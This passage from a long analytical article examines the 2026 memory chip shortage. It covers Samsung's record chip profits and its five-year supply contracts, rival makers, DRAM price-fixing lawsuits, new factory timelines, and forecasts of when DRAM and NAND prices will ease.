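Kim also expected unmet demand from 2026 to carry over into 2027. Suppose customers want 110 units of memory in 2026 and the industry makes 100. In 2027 they want another 125, and the industry makes 120. The shortfall in 2027 is 5 units if the unmet demand from 2026 has disappeared, but 15 if all of it carries over. Probably only some of it will, because a cloud company that couldn't fill its servers in 2026 will still want the memory a year later, while someone who repaired an old laptop may not buy a new one. Kim acknowledged that demand for phones and PCs was softening as prices rose, but said server demand was growing by more than enough to make up for it.

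On the supply side, he pointed to the years it takes to build a factory. Samsung's stocks of DRAM and NAND were also too low to meet the extra demand. It expected to ship only about 5% more DRAM bits in the third quarter than in the second. Gangwar mentioned a report that Samsung was trying to raise its memory output by almost 15%, partly for Apple. Even that would be a small increase compared with what customers wanted.

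### Record chip profits and a loss on phones

The table shows Samsung's operating profit in trillions of won. The second-quarter 2026 figures come from the company's own release, Samsung (2026), and the third-quarter figures from 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*.

| Business | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | under 0.4 | 89.2 | 106.5 |
| Phones and network equipment | 3.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
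| TVs and home appliances | – | slight loss | −0.2 |
| Whole company | 4.7 | 89.5 | 107.4 |

Samsung's chip profit in the second quarter of 2026 was more than 250 times as high as a year earlier, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Samsung Sees Chip Shortage Extending To 2028, Touts Long-Term Supply Deals* (2026), a Reuters story. The increase was so large mainly because profit was so low in the second quarter of 2025, when Samsung wrote down the value of its memory inventory and had one-off costs from restrictions on exports to China, as LEDinside's *Samsung Electronics Announces Second Quarter 2025 Results* (2025) explained. A fairer comparison is with the whole of 2025, when the company earned 43.6 trillion won, according to mt.co.kr (2026). It earned more than twice that in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

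Most of the increase came from prices. Kim said that Samsung shipped 10-odd percent more DRAM bits than in the previous quarter, at an average price that was about 45% higher. If shipments rose by 13%, then:

1.13 × 1.45 = 1.64

DRAM revenue would be up 64%, compared with 13% if prices had stayed the same. NAND prices rose faster than DRAM prices, by nearly 70%. The chip division kept 70% of its revenue as operating profit. A stronger dollar added about 3.1 trillion won to the whole company's profit.

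Samsung's phone and network equipment business lost 0.7 trillion won. A year earlier, it had made a profit of 3.1 trillion won on revenue of 29.2 trillion, according to Gülen (2025). Revenue rose to 33.2 trillion won, but costs rose by 7.8 trillion. Samsung blamed the cost of components. According to The News International, this was the mobile division's first quarterly loss on record. Earnings from network equipment improved, so phones must account for the whole decline.

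### How one company gains and loses from the same price

Samsung's phone division needs the same kind of memory that its chip division sells. Suppose the price of the memory in a Galaxy phone rises from $50 to $150, and the phone division raises the phone's price by $60. The phone division then earns $40 less on each phone. If it buys the memory from the chip division at the market price, the chip division earns $100 more on the same chips. Samsung as a whole earns $60 more per phone, which is the extra amount the customer pays.

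The phone division's loss is still a problem for Samsung, because the chip division could have sold that memory to a server manufacturer for $150. If a phone brings in less than the cost of its other parts plus the market price of its memory, Samsung would earn more by selling the memory and not building the phone.

Samsung gained far more from chips than it lost on phones and networks because it sells most of its memory to other companies. Chip profit rose by almost 89 trillion won between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the result for phones and networks worsened by 3.8 trillion won. But Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, thought the imbalance made Samsung more dependent than ever on memory prices and cloud companies. Chips provided about 99% of its operating profit in the third quarter.

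On the July call, the phone division's representative, Daniel Araujo, said Samsung wanted to use the component shortage to increase its share of the phone market. Its share rose in the third quarter. *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* (Baburajan, 2026) attributes that quarter's growth in phone revenue to new flagship and foldable models. Making its own memory may have helped Samsung, but the company didn't say whether its own phones get priority.

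### The five-year agreements

Samsung's long-term agreements run for five years, and once a year the two sides can agree to extend them by one year. A contract that runs to 2031 could be extended to 2032 after its first year, so it would again have five years left.

Kim said that by 30 July Samsung had signed agreements with the five largest data center companies and was in the final stages of talks with five more customers, but he did not name any of them.

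Both sides give something up:

- Samsung commits itself to supplying the agreed volumes. If prices rise, it can't simply sell those chips to someone who offers more.
- The customer commits itself to buying them. It also makes a large advance payment, part of which Samsung holds for the whole period. By July Samsung had received a quarter of these payments, but it wouldn't reveal their size.
- For common types of memory, the customer pays at least a minimum price, even if the market price falls below it.

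If the minimum is $10 per gigabyte and the market price falls from $26 to $6, the customer still pays $10. The customer would then be tempted to leave the contract, which the advance payment is meant to discourage. mt.co.kr (2026) reported that Samsung included the payments to make the contracts easier to enforce.

Customers may get some protection against high prices in return. TrendForce found that price ceilings were common in long-term agreements across the industry, though Samsung mentioned only minimum prices. Samsung's average DRAM price rose by about 45% in the second quarter, while TrendForce put the rise in contract prices for conventional DRAM at around 60%. HBM, which Samsung sells at prices set once a year, probably explains part of the gap, and the long-term agreements may explain some of the rest. Morningstar analyst Chen had expected a larger increase and suspected that these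 agreements already covered more of Samsung's sales than expected.

Samsung therefore gives up some profit in a boom to lose less in a slump. Kim said the company wanted its business to be less exposed to the industry's cycles, and to know more about future demand before it invests.

### What this leaves for phone and PC makers

Kim's most widely quoted figure was that the agreements would cover 60% to 70% of Samsung's capacity. According to the transcript, Samsung would reach that level once it had also completed the pending contracts, and Kim was measuring against its production plans for the coming years. The News International's summary reads as if the deals already signed covered that share. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중"*, reported that in October Samsung gave a more specific target of 60% to 70% of its 2030 capacity. The share under contract in 2027 may be lower.

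The rest could still be a tight fit for everyone else. Suppose Samsung makes 100 units of memory today and sells half to data centers, in line with Micron's estimate for the whole industry. Phones, PCs, cars and other products get the other 50. If Samsung later commits 65% of its output to data centers, 35% is left. Its total output would have to grow by 43% for the others to get as much as before:

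50 ÷ 0.35 = 143

This assumes that all the agreements are with data center companies, which was roughly true in July. By the end of October, Samsung had signed ten agreements and was negotiating ten more, and makers of phones, cars and network equipment had begun to take part. A phone maker with an agreement gets its memory from the 65%. Data center companies can also buy from the 35%, as they did when they ordered server modules on top of their contracts.

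Samsung originally planned to keep 30% to 40% of its capacity for customers without multi-year contracts. In July Kim said this was becoming harder because so many companies wanted contracts, including some that already had one. By October existing customers were asking for larger volumes and longer extensions than Samsung had expected, and it had little left to offer them.

The terms are harder for a small company to accept. A small laptop maker would have to pay in advance, promise to buy memory five years ahead and accept a minimum price. If it was paying $10 under its contract while a rival without one paid $6, its laptops would cost more to make. Without an agreement, it would have to compete every quarter for a shrinking share of the output.

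### The forecast of 29 October

Samsung repeated its forecast when it reported its third-quarter results. It expected AI-related demand to exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026, and supply to remain tight in 2028. In July Kim had pointed to customers' requests to support the 2028 prediction, while in October the company cited the combined views of several market research firms, 권 reported. Those firms get much of their information from memory makers and their customers, so their views add less independent support than they seem to.

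Samsung expected memory makers to invest much more in 2027, but said this would hardly increase the number of bits they produce in 2028. A factory begun in 2027 would not produce wafers until about 2030.

Samsung also expected the larger chips and extra metal wiring of HBM4E and HBM5 to hold back supply. If a chip's area grows by a quarter, a wafer holds a fifth fewer chips. Each added layer of wiring also requires more processing steps, so the same machines finish fewer wafers in a month. Samsung planned to start mass-producing HBM4E in the first half of 2027, so the effect should begin before any factory started in 2026 can add supply.

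Samsung had already sold all its HBM for 2027 at its target prices, and customers kept asking for more, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. Its HBM4 revenue had more than tripled in three months.

The quarter's operating profit was 107.4 trillion won, or about $80.4 billion, according to *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (Xinhua, 2026). The headline of *메모리 홀로 110조···삼성전자 107조 영업익의 그림자* (고, 2026) puts the profit from memory alone at 110 trillion won. Samsung doesn't publish this figure, but if it is right, memory had an operating margin of 78%, and the chip division's other businesses, which design chips and make them for other companies, lost about 3.5 trillion won.

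### SK hynix and Micron

All the large DRAM makers profited from the shortage. The table below combines TrendForce's estimates of revenue and market share with CXMT's own accounts. The growth figures are rough because they rely on Counterpoint's rounded market shares and on industry revenue being about 4.9 times its level a year earlier.

| Maker | DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 | Compared with Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|
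| Samsung | $73 billion | about 5.6 times |
| SK hynix | $55 billion | about 4.3 times |
| Micron | $40 billion | about 4 times |
| CXMT | $17.5 billion | about 9 times |

SK hynix probably grew more slowly than Samsung because it relies more on HBM, and HBM prices did not rise every quarter as ordinary DRAM prices did.

Micron told investors much the same thing about supply as Samsung did. It also signed binding multi-year contracts, but by June they covered only about a fifth of its DRAM. Its gross margin of more than 80% can't be compared directly with Samsung's 70%, which is an operating margin.

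SK hynix listed shares in the United States in 2026. Samsung's chief financial officer, Soon-Cheol Park, said his company had little need to raise money that way because its businesses generated enough cash.

### Does Samsung gain from predicting shortages?

Samsung has an interest in predicting a long shortage, because customers who believe the forecast are more likely to accept five-year contracts with a minimum price. Samsung was negotiating such contracts when Kim spoke. His forecast was also good news for shareholders. The News International reported that Ryu Young-ho, an analyst at NH Investment & Securities, described the July call as "one of the more reassuring calls we've heard in quite some time".

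Not all investors were convinced. Samsung's shares rose by as much as 8.4% that day but closed 0.7% lower, and SK hynix fell by 5.6%. Kim Seok-hwan, an analyst at Mirae Asset Securities, told Reuters that investors doubted how long the record margins could last. Another Korean analyst, Son In-joon, quoted in Fortune (2026), saw investors' attention moving from short-term earnings to whether those earnings would last. In August Chen lowered Morningstar's estimate of a Samsung share's value from 330,000 won, the figure in Morningstar's *Samsung Electronics* (2026), to 310,000 won because of a lower forecast for peak memory prices. Samsung's shares fell again after the October results, according to The Irish Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening* (2026).

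The behavior of Samsung's customers is better evidence of a long shortage than Samsung's own statements. Cloud companies make their own forecasts and want cheap memory, yet they paid in advance and accepted minimum prices. The number of signed agreements doubled between July and October. Samsung probably didn't just talk them into these terms, though they could be wrong about how much AI computing they will need, or afraid of being the only one left without memory.

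Samsung's contracts set a minimum price, which is useful only if the market price might fall below it. This suggests that Samsung isn't sure memory will stay scarce for the full five years. The contracts run to about 2031, well past the period the forecast covers, so Samsung can expect a shortage in 2028 and still protect itself against a glut in 2030.

Samsung also showed little sign of holding back finished chips. It shipped a record number of DRAM and NAND bits in the second quarter, and its inventory was low. It is harder to tell whether Samsung and its rivals could have built more factories earlier or given more of their wafers to ordinary DRAM, a question now before a court.

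### Price-fixing cases

DRAM makers have fixed prices before. Between 1999 and 2002 several of them discussed the prices they charged computer makers such as Dell and HP. After an investigation by the US Justice Department, four companies pleaded guilty and agreed to pay fines:

| Company | Year of agreement | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon | 2004 | $160 million |
| Hynix (now SK hynix) | 2005 | $185 million |
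| Samsung | 2005 | $300 million |
| Elpida (later bought by Micron) | 2006 | $84 million |

Micron avoided a fine by cooperating with the investigators. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine companies a total of €331 million for similar conduct, and again spared Micron, which had reported the cartel.

Later cases were harder to win because they involved no such admissions. US law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, but each may cut its own output, even after watching the others. Customers who sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in 2018 pointed out that all three had slowed their production growth at about the same time. A federal judge dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2022, because each company could have had good reasons to do this on its own. Federal courts have twice refused to infer an agreement from parallel production cuts, according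 to *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* (James, 2026).

In June 2026 a new group of customers sued the same three companies in a federal court in California, in a case called *Garciaguirre v. Samsung*. The 17 plaintiffs include small businesses and individual consumers, as Matei (2026) reported on 16 November in *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit against Samsung*. They accuse the companies of using their move to HBM as an excuse to keep production of ordinary DRAM low, according to Saleem (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix, And Micron Now Face A US Federal Class-Action Lawsuit*. They also accuse them of fixing prices, according to Hunt (2026), in *"DRAM oligopolists" are working together to inflate prices and choke supply*.

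By then a judge had allowed the case to go ahead, as TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) also reported. The judge found it plausible that the companies had colluded and compared them to "hawks flying in formation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit against Micron*. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could add up to an illegal agreement, so the ruling doesn't mean that the companies broke the law. It usually allows plaintiffs to demand internal emails and meeting records, which, unlike production figures, could settle whether the companies colluded.

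HBM production could help the plaintiffs' case if they can show that a company acting alone would have made less HBM. From early 2026, ordinary server memory brought in more revenue per wafer than HBM, according to TrendForce. On the July call, Kim said that Samsung balanced HBM and conventional DRAM "independent of the profitability difference". The plaintiffs could argue that a company would give up profit to make HBM, which keeps ordinary DRAM scarce, only if it expected its rivals to do the same.

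Samsung could have had innocent reasons to keep making HBM. It had promised HBM to customers at prices agreed before ordinary DRAM became so expensive. It also wanted to catch up with SK hynix in HBM, and a supplier that fails to deliver to Nvidia may lose its business for years. In July, Samsung and SK hynix were reportedly moving as much capacity as they could to server DDR5, the opposite of what the complaint suggests, although this did not ease the shortage for phones.

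CXMT's prices are also consistent with both a real shortage and a cartel. The company isn't a defendant, yet it charged as much as the defendants and grew faster than any of them, which a real shortage would explain. But a small competitor that can already sell everything it makes also has no reason to undercut a cartel's high prices. The well-documented surge in AI orders could have raised prices steeply without any agreement, though it would also have made an agreement easier to hide.

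### Costs, risks and past losses

Memory makers defend their profits by citing the cost of factories and the years when they lost money. Samsung's chip division lost more than 4 trillion won in the second quarter of 2023, according to asiae.co.kr's *Samsung Electronics Q2 Operating Profit 668.5 Billion KRW...Improved from Q1*. A company that starts building a factory during a boom may finish it in a slump, and leaving it empty won't recover the money spent. Kim said that Samsung set its minimum prices high enough to cover some of this risk.

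The risk is real, but the profits of 2026 were far larger than the earlier losses. Four quarters as bad as that one would have cost Samsung a little over 16 trillion won, an amount its chip division earned in two weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

Samsung did increase its investment, planning to spend 84.4 trillion won on buildings and equipment in 2026, including 76.8 trillion on chips. It spent about 28 trillion in the first half, leaving about twice as much for the second. Some of the money is for factories, including one in Texas, that make processors and other chips for outside customers, so not all of it will add memory production.

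Samsung also kept its policy of adding machines to its cleanrooms only when demand justifies them, which Kim called "disciplined supply management". The policy reduces Samsung's risk of another glut, but it also means that some of the space phone makers need for more memory production may stand empty until Samsung is confident of selling the chips. Lack of money was no longer the obstacle, since Samsung's third-quarter dividend came to 30 trillion won, more than the whole company had invested in the first half of the year.

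## How long can the shortage last?

DRAM will probably stay scarce through most of 2027 and start to get cheaper around the beginning of 2028, according to November 2026 forecasts from research firms and banks. The memory makers expected a longer shortage, and SK hynix predicted that it would last until 2030. Storage will probably get cheaper first, in early 2027. Even if DRAM prices fall in 2028 as forecast, they would still be about six times as high as in mid-2025.

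### The factories being built

SK hynix's first factory at Yongin, south of Seoul, is due to produce wafers before Samsung's new one at Pyeongtaek. Builders had completed the frame of its first section by mid-November, according to 이 (2026), in *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다*. SK hynix plans to open the first cleanroom in February 2027 and ship the first production wafers in the fourth quarter. *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027* (Han, 2026) describes the factory's three stacked production floors. The factory costs 31 trillion won (about $23 billion), according to 조 (2026), in *[르포] 31조원 투입한 용인 첫 팹 윤곽…SK하이닉스, 2027년 양산 준비 박차*.

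Samsung's next big site is P5, its fifth factory at Pyeongtaek. In July its frame was still going up while Samsung chose machine suppliers for the first production line, according to 권's *삼성 평택 5공장, 10조+α 반도체 장비 발주 임박* (2026). 东方财富网's *抢抓AI存储需求！三星加快建设P5晶圆厂 设备进厂提前至明年Q2* (2026) reported that Samsung later moved the machines' arrival forward to the second quarter of 2027.

| Site | Maker | First output | Size |
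|---|---|---|---|
| Hwaseong, former NAND lines | Samsung | By end of 2026 | About 15% more general-purpose DRAM capacity |
| Idaho, two plants | Micron | 2027 at the earliest | – |
| Yongin, first factory | SK hynix | Q4 2027 | 31 trillion won |
| P5, first line | Samsung | Probably early 2028 | – |
| Onyang, HBM plant | Samsung | June 2028 | – |
| P5, second building | Samsung | 2029 | 200,000–300,000 wafers a month |
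| Yongin, second factory | SK hynix | – | 35.2 trillion won |
| Cheongju M17 | SK hynix | – | 19.1 trillion won |

The Hwaseong figure comes from Chen (2026), in *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines*, and probably refers only to that campus, not all of Samsung. The figures for Onyang, the second Yongin factory and M17 come from 张 (2026), in *强劲的2027、审慎的2028*. The wafer figure for P5's second building would be 10% to 15% of the world's DRAM wafers, but its only source is an AI-written brief from DoNews, *三星提前半年启动平泽P5 Fab 2晶圆厂建设* (2026).

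### Why spending in 2027 adds little in 2028

Memory makers spend money on buildings and on the machines inside them, and the buildings take much longer to add to memory production. Samsung says it takes more than three and a half years to go from the start of construction to the first wafers. DoNews gives a faster schedule for P5's second building, with early work from June 2026 and production in 2029. Even at that pace, a building begun in 2027 would produce nothing until mid-2029 at the earliest. Much of the new money is for buildings. Micron invested more than $25 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, and its construction spending alone will rise by more than $10 billion in the next one, 张 reported.

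Installing machines in an existing hall yields chips much sooner than building a new one. At Yongin, SK hynix plans to ship its first production wafers eight to ten months after opening the first cleanroom. If Samsung takes as long at P5, its first wafers there will come out between December 2027 and April 2028.

A new line also starts small. One that grows evenly from nothing in January 2028 to 100,000 wafers a month in December would average about 50,000 a month, or 2.5% of the roughly two million that the world processes. If all of them are for HBM4E, at a trade ratio of 4 to 1, they would add only about 0.6% to the world's output in bits.

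Samsung's claim that investment in 2027 will hardly raise output in 2028 is therefore true of investment in new buildings but too strong for investment in machines. TrendForce expected DRAM output in bits to keep growing strongly from 2026 to 2028, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026).

The makers partly decide how fast the new halls fill up. SK hynix is putting up the shells of its buildings earlier than planned but will open the cleanrooms in stages, and it would slow its plans if demand fell short of expectations, according to 권 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "수요 예상 못 미치면 투자·생산계획 탄력 조정"*. Before it invests, it also checks whether its customers can finance their own plans. As at Samsung, a finished building therefore does not guarantee more memory.

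### What cloud companies plan to spend

In August TrendForce expected the large cloud companies to raise their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027 (TrendForce, *Memory Prices Soar*, 2026). On its October earnings call, SK hynix said it expected growth of more than 60% in 2027 (董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会：DRAM和HBM产能售罄至2029年，明年资本开支将“大幅增加*, 2026).

A lot of that money pays for higher prices. TrendForce expected memory to take 47% of the cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If they spent $100 in 2025:

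- 2026: $198 in total, of which $93 for memory and $105 for everything else
- 2027: $297 in total, of which $202 for memory and $95 for everything else

Spending on processors, buildings and power equipment would then fall by about 10% in a year when total spending rises by half. Either the 68% is too high, or the cloud companies will build less in 2027 than their budgets suggest. In the second case, demand for memory chips would grow much more slowly than spending on them. Such high spending on memory also gives the cloud companies a strong reason to look for ways to use less of it.

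### Power, processors and politics

Servers need electricity, buildings and processors as well as memory, so a lack of any of the other three can delay memory orders. SK hynix said that cloud companies had secured more than twice as much power for 2027 as for 2026. But a company can't use the power it has contracted until the grid operator connects its site, which can take years. The capacity to package HBM with AI processors also limits HBM orders, because chip companies don't need HBM for processors they can't finish.

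*삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies began cutting their 2027 orders for storage drives in the middle of the fourth quarter, partly because they couldn't get enough GPUs. Some also cut orders for server DRAM outside their long-term agreements. North American companies quickly bought that DRAM, but their extra orders for drives didn't make up for the Chinese cuts.

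In late November TrendForce found that buyers were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) gives three reasons: US policy might slow data center construction, Nvidia might change how it helps finance neoclouds, and governments were restricting the flow of advanced chips and rented computing power. すまほん!! adds that the worry about construction followed the US midterm elections, and that new US rules limit advanced AI chips for data centers that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

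### Models that need less memory

Engineers can reduce the memory a model needs without buying more hardware. In the earlier example of an 80-layer model, a context of 100,000 tokens took up 33 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing each number in one byte halves that to 16 gigabytes, usually with a small loss of accuracy. But operators may use the saved memory to serve more people or allow longer conversations, so demand for memory doesn't necessarily fall.

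Hardware companies are economizing too. Nvidia reportedly plans to use some HBM stacks with 8 layers instead of 12. With the same chips, that would cut each stack's capacity by a third. SK hynix answered that each chip in the newer HBM4E holds more, which makes up for much of the difference. If the chips go from 3 gigabytes to 4, an 8-layer stack would hold 32 gigabytes, 11% less than an older 12-layer stack. SK hynix thinks customers are spreading a limited supply over more processors. That is plausible, but SK hynix sells HBM and has an interest in investors believing it.

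Goldman Sachs named both memory savings and data center delays as the main risks to its forecast, 张 reported.

### When forecasters expect supply to catch up

In TrendForce's main scenario of 27 November, contract prices for conventional DRAM rise more slowly each quarter, level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. TrendForce expects new capacity and newer nodes to keep adding supply while server shipments grow more slowly. In its pessimistic scenario, prices fall from the fourth quarter of 2027. That would require server makers to cut orders further and companies throughout the supply chain to start using up their stocks, as GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) explains.

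Goldman Sachs expected demand for DRAM to exceed supply by 5.1% in 2027 and 1.2% in 2028, according to *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들* (김, 2026). Goldman cited CXMT's expansion and weaker demand from PC and phone makers. The 1.2% gap is smaller than the likely error in a two-year forecast, so Goldman is in effect predicting a balanced market in 2028. It revised its price forecast more for 2028 than for 2027, and now expected conventional DRAM to be 19% cheaper in 2028 than in 2027, compared with 5% in its previous forecast.

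Counterpoint expected DRAM prices to stabilize somewhat earlier, around mid-2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The brokerage GF Securities lowered its 2027 DRAM price forecast after the Chinese order cuts, EconoTimes reported in *GF Securities Lowers 2027 DRAM Price Forecast Amid Some China Order Cuts* (2026).

SK hynix bases its much later date on the difficulty of moving to newer nodes and the time it takes to build factories. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) also reported this date. The company also said that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. Some of those orders may be inflated, and some headlines wrongly applied the claim to all memory.

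| Forecaster | Date | DRAM forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 28 October | Shortage until 2030 | Sells memory |
| Samsung | 29 October | Shortage through 2028 | Sells memory |
| Morgan Stanley | 9 November | New factories from late 2027, lower profits from 2028 | Serves investors |
| Counterpoint | 18 November | Prices stable around mid-2027 | Sells research to the industry |
| Micron | November | 2027 and 2028 tighter than 2026 | Sells memory |
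| Goldman Sachs | 22 November | Near balance in 2028 | Serves investors |
| TrendForce | 27 November | Prices fall from early 2028 | Sells research to the industry |

Forecasters who don't sell memory agree fairly well with each other, but they may be using much of the same information. TrendForce also changes its dates quickly. As recently as 30 July it expected prices to keep rising in 2027, and in autumn 2025 it forecast about a quarter of the price increase that followed. It would not be surprising if these forecasts were six to nine months too early or too late.

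Device makers have said more about their costs than about when the shortage will end. Apple's guidance extends only to December 2026. IDC, which tracks the companies' sales, expected no recovery in the phone market before 2028.

*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. This probably refers to the supply left for smaller buyers, since total output is growing. Apacer, a module maker, similarly warned that its industry might get 70% less in 2027.

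### Cheaper is not cheap

Suppose DRAM contract prices rise by 7.5% in the first quarter of 2027 and 5.5% in the second, the middle of TrendForce's ranges of 18 November, and then stay flat. The average price in 2027 would be 12% above the level of late 2026. If Goldman is right about 2028:

1.12 × 0.81 = 0.91

DRAM would then cost 9% less in 2028 than at the end of 2026. The price had risen 6.7-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the end of 2026, so it would still be about 6.1 times its old level.

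NAND prices should fall sooner. TrendForce forecast that contract prices would drop by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and that all types would get cheaper from the second quarter. It expected makers to produce 25% to 30% more NAND bits in 2027, while Chinese cloud companies were buying fewer drives and device makers were fitting smaller ones. A laptop maker could therefore pay less for storage while the price of working memory was still rising.

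### Falling share prices

Investors became much more pessimistic about memory makers in the autumn. On 23 November Samsung's shares closed at 177,500 won, their lowest since March, and SK hynix's at 1,085,000 won, their lowest since April, 김 reported. Goldman cut its target prices for the two by 30% and 43% but still recommended buying both. In August it had called investors' worries excessive, according to 金融界's *高盛：市场对存储器行业担忧过度，重申三星电子及SK海力士“买入”评级* (2026).

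Share prices depend on the profits investors expect over many years, so they can fall while memory is still scarce. SK hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won for the third quarter, 80% of its revenue, less than four weeks before its shares reached that low. Goldman calculated that both companies' share prices already reflected no growth in cloud companies' spending in 2028 and memory prices 40% below its earlier forecast. The fall is decent evidence that investors fear a glut in 2028, but it doesn't indicate how many chips phone makers will get in 2027.

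### Doubts about financing

If AI companies ran short of money, the effect on memory would be more direct, because they would cancel or postpone server orders. On 21 November Elon Musk warned that the AI industry might need hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital if data centers started up late, 권 reported. Neoclouds are the most vulnerable because many of them depend on borrowed money.

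Samsung's Kim Yong-kwan, who heads strategy for its chip division, played this down on 18 November, saying that neoclouds make up only about 8% of the market. But the expected shortfall is also small, so even a small drop in demand would matter. If neoclouds bought 8% of all memory and halved their purchases, demand would fall by 4%. That is most of the DRAM shortfall Goldman expects for 2027 and more than three times the one it expects for 2028. If the 8% refers only to data centers, the effect would be about half as large. Larger cloud companies might also buy what the neoclouds gave up, as they did with the Chinese orders.

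### Weak phone and PC sales

The fall in phone and PC shipments freed memory equal to roughly a tenth of the DRAM sold in the third quarter. Makers shipped about 72 million fewer phones and 16 million fewer PCs than a year earlier. At an average of 8 gigabytes per phone and 16 per PC, those devices would have needed about 0.8 billion gigabytes of DRAM. Dividing the industry's revenue for the quarter by a price of $26 per gigabyte gives total sales of about 7.4 billion gigabytes.

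This was mostly a result of the shortage, though. High prices pushed device makers out of the market, and data centers bought the memory instead. Weak phone and PC sales would end the shortage only if data centers stopped buying the memory that device makers didn't.

### Spot and shop prices

DRAM spot prices slipped by just under 1% in late November, but a similar fall earlier in 2026 proved misleading. In the earlier fall, DDR5 kit prices dropped in shops in the United States, Europe and China, but TrendForce considered this a short-term adjustment by consumers because contract prices had held, PC Gamer reported. Contract prices kept rising afterwards.

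In December the cheapest 32-gigabyte DDR5 kits in Germany cost about €490 (Jakobi 2026, *RAM-Preise*). The 16 chips in such a kit would have cost about $965 on the spot market in late November. The kits' makers had evidently paid much less than that for their chips, so spot prices could fall a long way before these kits got cheaper.

### How the 2016–18 shortage ended

The previous long DRAM shortage ended abruptly in late 2018. Prices had risen since mid-2016 because phones used more memory, cloud companies were building data centers and memory makers had added little capacity. By 2018 new production lines were running, phone sales had weakened and the cloud companies had large stocks. The cloud companies then paused their purchases. The contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell 64%, from $8.19 in September 2018 to $2.94 in July 2019. Samsung's quarterly chip profit fell 70% in half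 a year, from 13.7 trillion won to 4.1 trillion.

Prices fell so fast partly because buyers can cut their orders much more than their use of memory. If a cloud company uses the same amount every week but reduces its stock from ten weeks' worth to six over a 13-week quarter, it buys only nine weeks' worth that quarter, 31% less than usual.

### Do multi-year contracts prevent a repeat?

Contracts make it more expensive for buyers to suddenly pause orders. SK hynix has five-year agreements with 14 customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, with agreed price ranges and deposits. Micron had signed 26 binding agreements by November, with $32 billion in prepayments and other financial commitments. TechInsights thinks such agreements may soften the usual swings in DRAM prices.

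The contracts are less likely to hold in a severe slump. Goldman estimated that conventional DRAM would have to cost 32% to 54% less than in its main forecast before customers gained financially from breaking their contracts. Since that forecast already includes a 19% fall in 2028, the price would have to drop by 45% to 63% from its 2027 average. The 64% fall of 2018–19 was slightly larger than the top of that range. Some of Micron's agreements don't set a price, so they protect its sales volumes but not its revenue.

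Contracts may even make prices fall faster for buyers without them. Suppose makers produce 100 units of memory, 50 of them under contract, and demand falls from 100 units to 90. Contract customers still have to take their 50, so other buyers want only 40 of the remaining 50. A 10% drop in total demand becomes a 20% drop in demand from buyers without contracts. The prices those buyers pay are therefore more likely to repeat 2018 than the makers' profits are. Many of them are small device makers, which had the most trouble getting memory in 2026 and would benefit first from a glut.

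### Three measurements to watch

| Measurement | Sign of easing | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM and NAND stock at Samsung and SK hynix | Above 4–5 weeks, the normal level | 2–4 weeks at the end of June 2026 |
| Quarterly change in conventional DRAM contract prices | Zero or below | +10–15% in Q4 2026 (forecast) |
| Spot price of 8-gigabit DDR4, compared with its contract price | Spot below contract | 53% above in late November 2026 |

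The makers' stock of unsold chips is probably the best early sign that the shortage is easing, because it grows before a company agrees to lower prices. The latest figure is a Goldman estimate from August and may be out of date. Customers can also hold large stocks while the makers hold little, as they did in 2018.

Contract prices show most directly what large device makers pay, but the spot price gives an earlier signal. The spot price would have to fall by more than a third to reach the November contract price of $28, and it was falling by less than 1% from one reading to the next.
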